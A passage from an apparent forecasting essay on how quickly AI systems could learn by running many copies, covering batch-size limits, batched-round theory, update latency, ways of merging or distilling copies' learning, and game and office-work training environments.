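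The pattern also appears in language models. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* reports that the critical batch size rises as the model and its training data grow together, for models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so applying the trend to a frontier model means extrapolating a long way.

Gwern also cited *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), in which Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested the largest possible batch size. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. With ordinary training in batches of 128, the classifier made 117,000 updates over 300 passes through the photographs and then classified 95.7% of new images correctly. When every update used all 50,000 photographs, it reached the same accuracy after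 3,000 updates.

That is 39 times fewer updates, but it took ten times as many passes through the data and a lot of tuning. Switching to full batches for 300 passes gave 75% accuracy, and 3,000 passes gave 87%. Limiting the size of each update raised this to 94%, and an extra penalty term, which imitates a side effect of small batches, accounted for the remaining gain. Geiping and colleagues were interested in theory and describe full-batch training as far less efficient than ordinary training. Gwern extrapolated from their result that someone with unlimited hardware could finish 39 times sooner, but the penalty term makes each update slower.

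Fitting the formulas of McCandlish and colleagues to the two runs gives a B* of about 5,400 photographs and an S_min of about 2,700 updates. The fit is crude, because the runs used different settings and nobody had tuned the first one to use few updates. Taken at face value, it means the full-batch run used only about a tenth more updates than the minimum, and the remaining updates had to happen one after another.

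### Why an agent cannot learn everything in one round

All 50,000 photographs existed before training began, but when an agent learns by acting, what it sees depends on its current abilities. It therefore needs a minimum number of rounds, however large the batches are. Mathematicians have studied two versions of this problem, with very different results.

The simpler one is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner chooses repeatedly among K options, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed average. It tries to get a total reward as close as possible to that of someone who knew the best option from the start. In the batched version, the learner must divide its T choices into a few rounds and sees the results only at the end of each round. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives clinical trials as an example, since doctors treat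 groups of patients at the same time and use the results to design the next trial.

A learner needs very few rounds to do almost as well as one that updates after every trial. With M rounds and T trials, the worst-case loss grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million trials, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of options, the loss is a million with one round, 10,000 with two, about 2,700 with three and 1,250 with five, compared with 1,000 for a learner that updates after every trial. The number of rounds needed to get close to this optimum grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, so squaring the number of trials adds about one round. Gao and colleagues also prove that letting the learner choose the size of each round as it goes hardly helps.

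A stricter standard measures the loss against how far apart the options are, and it requires more rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a constant times the logarithm of T, which is around 14 for a million trials, is enough. Further rounds cannot reduce the loss by more than a constant factor. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which covers the case of two options, notes that clinical practice often uses far fewer rounds than this.

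These results assume that the options never change and that all of them are available from the first trial, so choosing one never opens up another. Extra rounds then help only by moving trials away from bad options, and a developer who didn't mind wasting trials could test every option in a single large round. Choosing between two finished web page designs fits these assumptions, but learning a profession doesn't.

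Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study the version in which an episode has H steps and what happens at each step depends on what the agent did before. They call each round a deployment, and they ask how few deployments an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy if it can collect a large batch of episodes in each. The batch size must be fixed in advance and may grow only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem. Without this limit, one deployment would be enough, since the agent could try an astronomical number of policies at once.

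Their theorem covers problems in which the rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation are linear functions of d features of the current situation and action. For any algorithm, some problem of this kind needs at least about H / log_d(N·H) rounds, where H is the number of steps per episode and N is the number of episodes per round. If an episode has 100 steps, d is 10 and a million copies run one episode each, the bound is about 12 rounds, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With a billion copies, it is about nine.

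The logarithm arises because an agent that does not know what to do at some step can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly several times in a row shrinks exponentially. A thousand times as many guesses therefore get the best copy only a few steps further. The agents learn from those few steps and start guessing from there in the next round. Huang and colleagues give the example of a multi-stage medical treatment. If the first stage does not work, patients drop out, and the doctors get too little data to improve the second. Similarly, a beginner at the video game Breakout never sees a screen on which most of the bricks are gone.

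The minimum number of rounds also depends on whether the copies behave differently from one another. If every copy in a round must use the same policy, and that policy always responds to the same situation in the same way, the minimum rises to about d times H, or 1,000 rounds in the example. Using a mixture of policies brings it back to about H. Huang and colleagues found algorithms that come close to both minimums for this class of problem.

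For large neural networks, the theorem is best read as a warning about the limits of running more copies. It holds for every algorithm, so a better optimiser or a bigger data centre would not help on a problem with this structure. It does not show that any particular job has the structure, because it describes the hardest problem in its class and a learner that starts with no knowledge of it. A pretrained model may know what the later stages look like before it reaches them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rounds can fall if episodes start from a wide range of situations, or if the agent can reach every situation within a few steps. A simulator that can start a game halfway through provides that range of starting situations, and AlphaStar's recorded human games did something similar.

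On the other hand, the theorem is probably too optimistic for present systems. The algorithms that reach the lower limit rely on the linear structure and learn as much as possible from every round. Gradient descent changes the policy a little at a time and usually needs thousands of updates, each on fresh experience. Huang and colleagues say their core idea extends to more general models, but that is not a reason to expect a large network to learn a hundred-step task in 12 rounds.

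### Overlapping the rounds

Suppose that collecting a batch of experience takes three days and the results take another 30 to arrive. If each round waits for the one before, a hundred rounds take 3,300 days, or about nine years. If the developers instead use asynchronous collection, sending out a new batch every three days with the newest policy they have, the first results arrive on day 33 and more arrive every three days after that. The hundredth update then comes on day 330.

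Overlapping batches gives a tenfold saving in updates but a much smaller one in steps that depend on earlier results. An agent that acts on day 60 has learned only from actions that other agents took before day 30. In 330 days, the longest possible chain of actions that each build on the previous result has ten links. If the task involves a dozen discoveries, each dependent on the last, it takes at least 396 days, however many batches overlap.

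The pending results also come from stale policies, which are about ten versions old by the time the agent can learn from a batch. Many of the episodes show mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, or end before reaching the situations it has trouble with, so some of the work the copies do to collect them is wasted.

Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to episodes that the current policy would have been more likely to produce, but the weights multiply along an episode. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 actions, the episode counts about a million times, and one lucky attempt can outweigh all the others. Huang and colleagues rule out an extreme form of this method, in which the agent collects a single batch of episodes by acting at random and then reweights them to judge every possible policy, because it would need exponentially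 many episodes. Practical versions cap the weights, which keeps learning stable but makes the correction incomplete.

Delay also makes large updates risky, because developers may make several more changes in the same direction before they learn that the first was a mistake. They can take smaller steps, but then they need more updates and lose some of the time they saved. The size of this slowdown depends on how fast the policy is changing, so no general figure exists. A policy that has nearly finished learning differs little from its version of a month ago, so its old data is almost as good as new. Early in training, month-old data could be nearly useless. OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it reused its games, which suggests that the slowdown can be noticeable even without long delays, although some of it may have come from repeating the data rather than from the data's age.

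### The shortest time for one update

Even with all the data ready, the updates have to happen one after another, because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Within an update, each layer of the network also has to wait for the layer before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, treat these two dependencies as the main obstacle to ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* presents the argument in a simple form:

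**shortest training time = (D/B) × 4 × L × t**

D is the number of tokens in the training data, B is the number in each batch, L is the number of layers, and t is the delay while chips exchange results after a matrix multiplication. The factor of four comes from assuming two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 120 layers and a delay of nine microseconds, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and adding chips does not reduce this minimum.

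Epoch AI assumes a batch of four million tokens and 20 tokens of training data per parameter. On those assumptions, a run of 1e24 FLOP needs about half a million updates, and the delays add up to about half an hour, which is the minimum time for the run. A run of 1e28 FLOP, the median of the adjusted lifetime anchor, needs about 46 million updates and takes at least a little over two days. The minimum time grows with the square root of compute and reaches three months at about 2e31 FLOP, a limit Epoch AI calls the latency wall.

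Delays in moving data within and between chips become a problem sooner. In a three-month run of more than about 2e28 FLOP, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. When Epoch AI published this in 2024, the largest known run was about 400 times smaller. If the second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the largest is now about 20 times smaller. Larger batches would be the most promising way around the delays. Epoch AI cites a fit by Zhang and colleagues in which the useful batch size grows roughly with the square root of the training data, which would raise the threshold to about 3e30 FLOP.

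Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* repeats the latency calculation for chips in different servers, which take longer to communicate than chips in the same one. Each layer then takes up to 400 microseconds per update. With batches of 60 million tokens, a speculative figure for GPT-4, the largest run that fits into nine months is 7e30 FLOP. That is still hundreds of times the adjusted lifetime anchor, so the minimum time per update hardly affects the calendar estimate for a learner that reads text in huge batches.

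A learner like Byrnes's, which lives one life in order, cannot spread its updates over a batch in the same way. If it makes one update per subjective second and each takes 4.3 milliseconds, a lifetime of experience takes at least 50 days. At ten updates per subjective second, it takes at least 500 days. At Byrnes's speed of 80 subjective seconds per second, there is time for about three updates per subjective second. His 140 days are therefore possible on these figures, but the learner could not go much faster unless the network had fewer layers, the chips responded sooner, or the copies could share experience.

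### Choosing R for a real task

For a real task, the number of rounds must be at least the number of updates the training method needs on fresh experience, and at least the number of times the agent must succeed at something before it can start to practise the next thing.

Small experiments can give the first count. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, the number of updates plotted against 1/B is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at S_min. Two runs that reach the same level of skill with different batch sizes are enough to draw the line, though more would be safer. In the worked example, the runs take 110,000 updates with 100 copies and 20,000 with 1,000 copies, so S_min is 10,000. If the developers can make ten good updates from each round of experience, R is about 1,000. An S_min measured at a low level of skill will be too small for a higher level, which takes more updates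 to reach.

For the second count, the forecaster can list the stages of the task and mark those that an agent cannot reach without doing well at an earlier one. An agent learning to sell software, for example, has to win a first meeting before it can practise negotiating a price. Recordings, a simulator that starts partway through the task, or knowledge from pretraining can each remove a stage from the list. The remaining dependent stages form a chain that overlapping the rounds does not shorten. For a task with few stages, the first count will usually be much larger, but each of those updates may be quick. When results take months to arrive, even a short chain can take longer than thousands of quick updates.

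Each round also takes more time than calculating an update. Huang and colleagues note that a new medical, teaching or recommendation policy has to pass internal tests before it goes live, and that a new policy for a robot can require work on the hardware. This time belongs in u in the calendar-time formula, and it can be longer than the time spent collecting data. A forecaster who takes u from a laboratory's training logs will leave it out.

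If the estimate of R is too low, developers will first notice that adding copies stops helping sooner than expected. In the earlier example of one lifetime in 100 rounds of day-long episodes, the gains ended at about 116 copies. If they instead end at around 12, then R = E/(N·h) is nearly 1,000 rounds, and the estimated calendar time rises from 100 days to almost three years.

In practice the gains from more copies fade gradually, so developers need a rule for judging when further gains have become small. At the critical batch size, doubling the number of copies cuts the number of updates by a quarter. Once a doubling cuts updates by less than that, developers already have most of the possible gain from more copies.

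Copies can also stop helping because they repeat one another's experience, which raises E but not R. The developers can check for this by giving the copies different tasks or policies, as in Byrnes's example of trucks, baking and sandcastles. If progress speeds up again, the copies were duplicating each other's work, and if it doesn't, the learner is probably waiting for the next round.

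## Combining what many copies learn into one model

If a thousand copies of a model each practise something different, the result is a thousand models that have each learned one thing. To combine that learning in one model, developers can average the copies' updates at every step, average the copies' weights from time to time, train one model to imitate several specialists, or have the copies write notes for one another. The choice affects u, the update time in the calendar-time formula, and determines how soon one copy can build on what another has learned.

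### Sharing gradients at every step

In the standard method, every copy starts with the same parameters and computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. The machines average these gradients and every copy makes the same update, so the copies are identical again before the next batch.

Averaging the copies' gradients gives the same result, apart from rounding, as one machine working through the whole batch. However, the copies have to exchange gradients at every update, and for a network with 300 billion parameters, a gradient takes up 600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. They also have to wait for the slowest copy. If only one copy in a million finds a useful trick, its gradient counts for a millionth of the update unless the training method gives it extra weight, so the copies may have to find the trick many times before the model uses it reliably.

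### Averaging the weights now and then

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces communication between copies. Each copy trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of updates, then sends the total change in its parameters. The training program averages these changes and applies the average to the shared model as if it were a single large gradient, and every copy restarts from the result. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained eight copies this way on a standard collection of web text. The copies did as well as eight that exchanged gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication. For the 300-billion-parameter network, the same reduction would bring communication down to about 1.2 gigabytes per update on average. A follow-up, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), explains that the chips within one copy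 should ideally be close together and connected by fast links, so that only the infrequent exchanges between copies travel further.

The drawback is that a copy cannot use what the others have found until the next exchange. If the copies exchange every 500 updates, a discovery can take that long to reach the others. DiLoCo's copies also learned from existing web text, so the experiment did not test agents that gather their own experience. Those agents would drift apart in what they see as well as in their parameters.

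In the extreme case, called weight merging, the copies train separately to the end and developers average their weights once. The averaging takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Researchers judge the result by its recovery rate, the merged model's improvement over the shared starting model divided by the specialized copies' improvement. At 100%, the merged model matches the specialized copies on average.

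The reported share of specialists' gains that merging recovers varies widely. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, merged sets of three specialists for four language models. The best merges recovered 99.0% of the gains for a model with 8 billion parameters and 87.3% for one with 1.7 billion. Across the four models, merging recovered 96.6% when the specialists covered different areas and 87.9% when all three had trained on similar multi-step tasks. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists from an industrial project. Simple averaging recovered 24% of their gains, and the best merging method recovered 42%.

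The difference probably comes from how far the specialists had moved from their starting point. Xie and colleagues trained theirs only with reinforcement learning, which tends to change a network little. Liang and colleagues first trained theirs on large sets of worked examples. Averaging the starting model with six specialists moves the parameters only a seventh of the way towards each specialist. Business understanding improved mostly early on that path, but general reasoning and multi-step tool use improved little or not at all until the parameters were close to the specialist's.

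### Distillation, with a student that acts and a teacher that grades

Distillation combines behaviour instead of parameters. A student model learns to give each possible next token a probability similar to the one a trained model, the teacher, would give it. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from transcripts of the teacher's work, so an early mistake can put it in a situation that never occurs in the transcripts. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

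On-policy distillation has the student play and the teacher grade every move. With several specialists, it works as follows:

1. Developers train one specialist for each domain, all from the same starting model, and then freeze them.
2. The student, which also begins as the starting model, gets a task and writes its own answer.
3. The specialist for that domain reads the answer and calculates, for each token, the probability that it would have written the same token at that point.
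4. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher 5%, the score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3.
5. The training program makes tokens with negative scores less likely and tokens with positive scores more likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

The average score with its sign reversed is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's:

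**KL(student ‖ teacher) = average of (log p_student − log p_teacher)**

The average runs over the student's own answers, and the divergence is zero when the two models behave identically.

Very little data has to pass between the models. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model built from seven specialists, describes sending one number per token, so a 5,000-token answer requires sending 5,000 numbers instead of a 300-billion-number gradient. Grading also doesn't take more computation when there are more specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. The system sends each task to exactly one teacher and loads the teachers onto the chips in turn.

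Grading every token also gives the student more to learn from than reinforcement learning, which usually gives one grade per answer. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, although the cubes would melt. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from what came before. In another of the company's experiments, a model took 70 updates of reinforcement learning to reach a certain level in mathematics. The original model reached that level in fewer than ten updates when it learned from the trained one by distillation.

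In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the full procedure at the electronics company Xiaomi. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, and trained one specialist each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The mathematics and instruction specialists each trained on about 175,000 attempts, and the software specialist on about 150,000. The researchers then compared several ways of combining the three skills in one model, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1.

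| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from the three specialists | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains together | 0.882 |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes to the starting model | 0.857 |
| Training on the specialists' transcripts | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Plain average of the specialists' parameters | 0.328 |

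The distilled student leveled off at the specialists' level after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, a seventh to a fifth as many as the specialists had used. Ma and colleagues ran two of the three sets of tests only once, so the smaller gaps in the table may be partly noise. They also applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, which matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks.

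Xie and colleagues dispute that the student needs to act at all. When they tuned each method separately and kept only the teachers' successful transcripts, training on those transcripts recovered about as much as on-policy distillation. For any one model, the four distillation methods differed by at most 4.6 percentage points. On-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), not counting the one-time computation needed to produce the transcripts. Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons, and the advantage of on-policy training shrank in all of them. The transcript score in the table is therefore best read as a lower bound on what well-tuned transcript training could do.

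### Notes in a shared memory

Copies can also pool what they learn without changing any parameters. When an agent finishes a task, it writes a note on what worked, and the system saves the note where every copy can find it. Before starting a similar task, another copy searches the notes and reads the relevant ones as part of its input. Each note is perhaps a few hundred words long and can be useful within seconds, whereas the other methods require an update first.

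This works for facts and procedures, such as which form a supplier requires or why a program crashes on Mondays. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Thinking Machines makes this distinction in its discussion of distillation. A scientist can explain a finished discovery in a few sentences, but someone who hears an athlete explain a skill still has to practise it.

A wrong note can mislead every copy at once, because it isn't averaged with what other copies learned. Only a limited number of notes fit in the input, so as the store grows over the years, the copies depend more on the search finding the right ones. Developers can measure the benefit by giving the same tasks to copies with and without access to the notes. They should include tasks the notes don't cover, where irrelevant advice may do harm.

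### What pooling does to the calendar

Suppose three teams train one specialist each, in parallel, for 100 days, and distillation then takes two days. The combined model is ready on day 102, whereas training the three skills one after another would take 300 days. If one of the skills takes 100 days because each round has to wait for real-world results, no distillation method can produce the combined model before day 100. But another team's model, built a year later, can learn the skill through distillation in two days, and a copy of the combined model has it immediately.

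An estimator should therefore count the first collection of experience in full and treat the repeats as adding almost nothing. Using the distilled student's 25,000 attempts as E would be a mistake, because the student could learn that quickly only by learning from a specialist that had already made 175,000 attempts.

The distillation itself takes little time. Liang and colleagues report 585 GPU-hours for combining their six specialists, which is about 18 hours on their 32 chips if all of them ran throughout. Xie and colleagues used eight chips, which comes to about two days for on-policy distillation and two or three hours for training on transcripts. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, and larger ones would take longer or need more chips.

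For slow tasks, the choice of method matters more than these figures show. A student that learns on-policy has to act, so in a task with many steps it must wait for the environment to respond to each one. It does not have to wait for the final outcome, because the teacher grades the steps directly. *Motif 3* describes switching off the grading of outcomes during distillation. A student learning to sell could thus train on its conversations without waiting months to see whether the customers sign, but it would still need customers to talk to. A student that learns from recorded transcripts can train without talking to customers or waiting for outcomes.

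Ma and colleagues then trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from their combined model. The new specialists scored 1.030 on the same scale, and a second distillation raised the combined model's score from 0.937 to 0.986. The second set of specialists could not begin training until the first distillation had finished, so each cycle adds calendar time.

### Where the combined model falls short

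A network trained on something new often gets worse at what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by repeating tests of the old skills after the new training. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat data mixed into the training, the instruction score fell only to 79%, but the document score reached only 36%. The company then ran on-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher, which raised the instruction score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

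A good recovery rate does not rule out forgetting, because it covers only the specialists' own subjects. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers on three multi-step tasks. Training on transcripts recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains, but the student lost an average of 14.8 points on tests outside those tasks. With on-policy distillation, the student recovered only 73.3% of the gains but lost 3.3 points.

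Lessons can also conflict. Researchers detect this by testing each domain separately, because the average can rise while one domain falls. When Liang and colleagues combined six specialists using ordinary on-policy distillation, the student recovered 30% of the specialists' gains overall but became worse than the starting model at multi-step business tasks. Answers to those tasks averaged 5,400 tokens, compared with 1,100 for perception tasks, so the business tasks dominated the training without benefiting from it. Liang and colleagues gave every specialist equal weight regardless of answer length, and used a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher to protect existing skills. Their main training stage recovered 91.3% of the gains with both changes, 60.7% without equal weighting, and 60.8% without the extra teacher. A short final stage brought the full method to 97.0%.

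Sending each task to one specialist teacher prevents two teachers from grading the same answer differently, but it does not ensure that the teacher is good. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can leave the student worse than it was before training if developers accept every teacher without checking its quality.

The student may also fail to learn from a teacher because the two models are too different. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model that was not trained from the student's starting point. The student's score on one competition test fell from 51.5% to 45.6%, and to under 1% with a variant of the method that uses more of the teacher's probabilities. The same problem can arise between models with a common origin. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a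 student struggled to learn tool use and medicine from teachers trained on worked examples, but succeeded with a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning.

Copies are harder to combine the further they drift apart, which matters for Byrnes's example of trucks, baking and sandcastles. Liang and colleagues show that, with a carefully tuned procedure, developers can recover nearly everything from six specialists that had drifted far apart. However, their method requires all the specialists to share an architecture and a starting model, and six is far fewer than the thousands or millions of copies in the calendar estimates.

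### Learning after deployment

Combining specialists has become common in the final training of large models. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with on-policy distillation from several teachers. Published accounts describe this as a separate training stage that produces a finished model. Continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring skills without losing old ones, is less advanced. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues still called it a fundamental challenge in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026).

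One distillation method turns examples in a model's input into lasting changes to its parameters. A copy of the model that can see demonstrations of a task acts as the teacher, and the model learns to behave the same way without seeing them. A similar method could in principle move the contents of a shared memory into the model's parameters. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between training on new material and distilling from an earlier version of the model to restore what it has forgotten.

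Thinking Machines reports only one such cycle, and Ma and colleagues only two. If a model updated every day and each update removed 1% of what remained of an old skill, less than 3% of the skill would be left after a year unless something restored it. Thinking Machines also found that ordinary training on a model's own answers, which should change nothing, made it worse at following instructions. A developer who wants daily updates therefore has to spend time testing and repairing old skills in every round.

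### Steinhardt's forecast of 2,500 years a day

The best-known estimate of how fast copies could learn together comes from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023). He credits the underlying argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Copies of a model have identical parameters, so they can pool their gradients through a central server, which people cannot do.

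Steinhardt estimated that the organisation training a large model in 2030 would have enough computation for that model to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, taking 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought. If the training run lasts at most 1.2 years, the same hardware can run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. As a check, he estimated that the 13 million people who used ChatGPT each day in January 2023 generated about 50,000 person-days of text a day, at a few minutes of text each. Twenty times as much use would generate a million person-days of text a day.

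He rounded both estimates to a million copies. A million copies gain a million days of experience per day, which is about 2,700 years (he rounded this to 2,500), or about 85 of the lifetimes used in the lifetime anchor. His range for the computation was 400,000 to 10 million years of work, so the same arithmetic gives about 900 to 23,000 years of experience per day.

His claim that so many copies could learn efficiently depends on the critical batch size. The claim holds up well for a learner with a lot to learn. At the speed he uses, a million copies produce about 730 billion tokens a day, enough for 12,000 batches of 60 million tokens each, the batch size Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.

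The supply of experience did not limit training in one present-day example, the three specialist models of Ma and colleagues. The specialists made about 500,000 attempts, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens in two of the domains and 65,536 in the third. That is at most 21 billion tokens, which at Steinhardt's human speed would take one copy 80 years and a million copies 42 minutes. But the specialists learned from these attempts in small batches, using each batch for one update. If the stated batch of 144 means 144 tasks with eight attempts each, the mathematics specialist needed about 150 updates in a row. This was an academic-scale test on a medium-sized model, and leading developers certainly use more experience.

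Averaging gradients also doesn't prevent forgetting, and computing a useful gradient requires some signal of which answers were good, which conversations with live users often lack. The forecast therefore better describes 2,500 years of experience gathered per day than 2,500 years of learning. That experience also comes from a million copies working for one day each, so no copy has followed a problem for longer than a day. A skill that requires 100 day-long rounds, each building on the last, would still take 100 days to learn, and the copies would go through about 270,000 years of experience in that time.

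## Digital tasks: running practice faster than real time

A round of practice on a computer can often take less than a day. When DeepMind's AlphaZero was learning chess, it finished a game in about three seconds. Much programming and office work also happens entirely on a computer, so developers can try to speed up practice at these tasks in the same way.

Four properties of digital tasks help shorten calendar time, each through a different term of the formula. Developers can copy the task, so that many agents practise it at once (N). They can run it faster than a person works (s). A program can score the result within minutes, which removes most of the feedback delay (d). Developers can reset the task after a failed attempt, or start it partway through, which can reduce the number of rounds (R). Many digital tasks have only some of these properties. A tax return, for example, is easy to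 copy and reset, but checking it properly may take an accountant.

### Three game programs

AlphaZero had all four. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from the rules and random moves and learned by playing against itself. In chess it played 44 million games in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The finished program won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest.

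During training, AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 80 moves lasted 3.2 seconds. Two people taking a minute per move would need 80 minutes, or 1,500 times as long. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours by running about 4,300 at once on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. Played one after another at a minute per move, those games would take about 6,700 years. Another 64 chips updated the network 700,000 times, more than 20 times a second, without waiting for games to finish. If each update had had to wait for a new game to be played from start to finish, training would have taken 26 days, or over a century at a minute per move.

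OpenAI Five and AlphaStar gained their experience by playing many games at once, each at roughly the speed people play. Berner and colleagues ran Dota 2 at about half its normal speed because the same machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many games. OpenAI reported an average of 250 years of play a day, which at that speed means about 180,000 games at once. DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at a time for each of AlphaStar's twelve agents, according to a passage from its methods that Gwern quotes. Each agent played some 1,100 to 2,200 years in 44 days, so a match ran at between half speed and slightly above normal speed.

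| Program | Training time | Experience | Speed of one game | Games at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 9 hours | 6,700 years, at a minute per move | 1,500 times human speed | about 4,300 |
| AlphaStar | 44 days | 13,000 to 27,000 years | 0.6 to 1.1 times | 192,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 180 days over ten months | 45,000 years | 0.5 times | about 180,000 |

These totals depend on what one counts. In 2018 OpenAI Five played 180 years of games a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports 900 years because it counts each of the five players on a team separately.

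A training game of Dota 2 could take two hours. If OpenAI had waited for each game to end before updating the policy, it could have made only about 2,200 updates in 180 days. Early in the project, Berner and colleagues collected whole games before learning from them. The data was several hours old when it arrived, and the updates it produced were often useless or harmful. The team then changed the system so that each game sent in its data after every 34 seconds of play, about once a minute, and collected the newest policy about as often. At that rate, the system could produce about 260,000 versions of the policy in 180 days.

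Learning from a fragment of a game worked because the reward covered events along the way, such as killing opponents and collecting resources, as well as winning. Without these intermediate rewards, most fragments would have contained nothing to learn from, and h in the formula would have stayed at two hours instead of falling to about a minute.

Extra machines helped less than proportionally. In small experiments on the early part of training, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times larger sped up learning about 2.5 times. They estimated that Rerun, the two-month repeat of the training, would have taken at least five months with the smaller batch. By the time OpenAI Five lost to professional players in 2018, OpenAI had already committed most of the project's computing to it, so the only way to give it eight times as much compute was to keep training.

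### Turning office work into a game

OpenAI said after the project that this much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. Companies have since tried to build simulations of programming and office work. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, has compared the work to "creating a very boring video game".

An environment for a coding agent usually consists of a sealed virtual computer, a set of files, a written task and the tools a programmer would use. The training system starts a fresh copy, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs programs until it declares the job finished or reaches a limit. A scoring program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the system records the reward and deletes the copy. The model typically attempts each task many times, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts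 that did better than the group's average.

Computer-use environments work similarly. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Mechanize's virtual workspaces contain email inboxes, the chat program Slack, code editors and browsers. A scorer can inspect the workspace at the end of a task, for example to check whether the right invoice reached the right customer.

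Cotra sketched much of this in 2020. She suggested rewarding a coding model when its code runs without errors, passes tests, or gets good ratings from human reviewers, and letting the model write some of the tests. She expected such training to have a short horizon because the signals arrive quickly.

### Mechanize's estimate of 10,000 years

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), estimate in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* how much practice material this approach would need. They start from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them all. The model's reinforcement learning used about 6e23 FLOP. They put a frontier model's pretraining at about 6e26 FLOP, so matching that would take a thousand times as much practice, or about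 6,000 years of human working time. They round this to an order of magnitude of 10,000 years and compare it with the total effort behind large software projects such as Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

The estimate counts each task once, however often the model attempts it. With 64 attempts per task, 10,000 years of tasks become 640,000 years of practice, or about 20,000 human lifetimes. The 10,000-year figure should therefore not go into the formula as E.

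At their ratio of 1e23 FLOP per year of tasks, the lifetime anchor's raw 1e24 FLOP would cover about ten years of tasks, and its adjusted median of 1e28 would cover about 100,000. These figures assume the same number of attempts and passes through the data as for DeepSeek-R1, and Barnett and colleagues say there is little data on this. Their estimate is also about spending and does not predict what a model could do after 10,000 years of tasks. They expect that much training to produce strong software agents but doubt that it would automate all work, because management and open-ended planning would remain difficult.

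At 16 hours per task, 10,000 years of practice is 5.5 million tasks. If an engineer needed a week to build each one, building them all would take about 110,000 engineers a full year. Barnett and colleagues propose to avoid this work with replication training, in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program defines the correct behaviour, and many programs to copy are available online. Simple command-line tools would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games.

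Developers are also spending heavily on environments. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The Chinese company Z.ai has built pipelines that automate the construction of environments from start to finish, according to a second-hand account on traeai.

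### A 16-hour task in the formula

Suppose developers want to train a model on programming tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours. The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a mid-sized software project:

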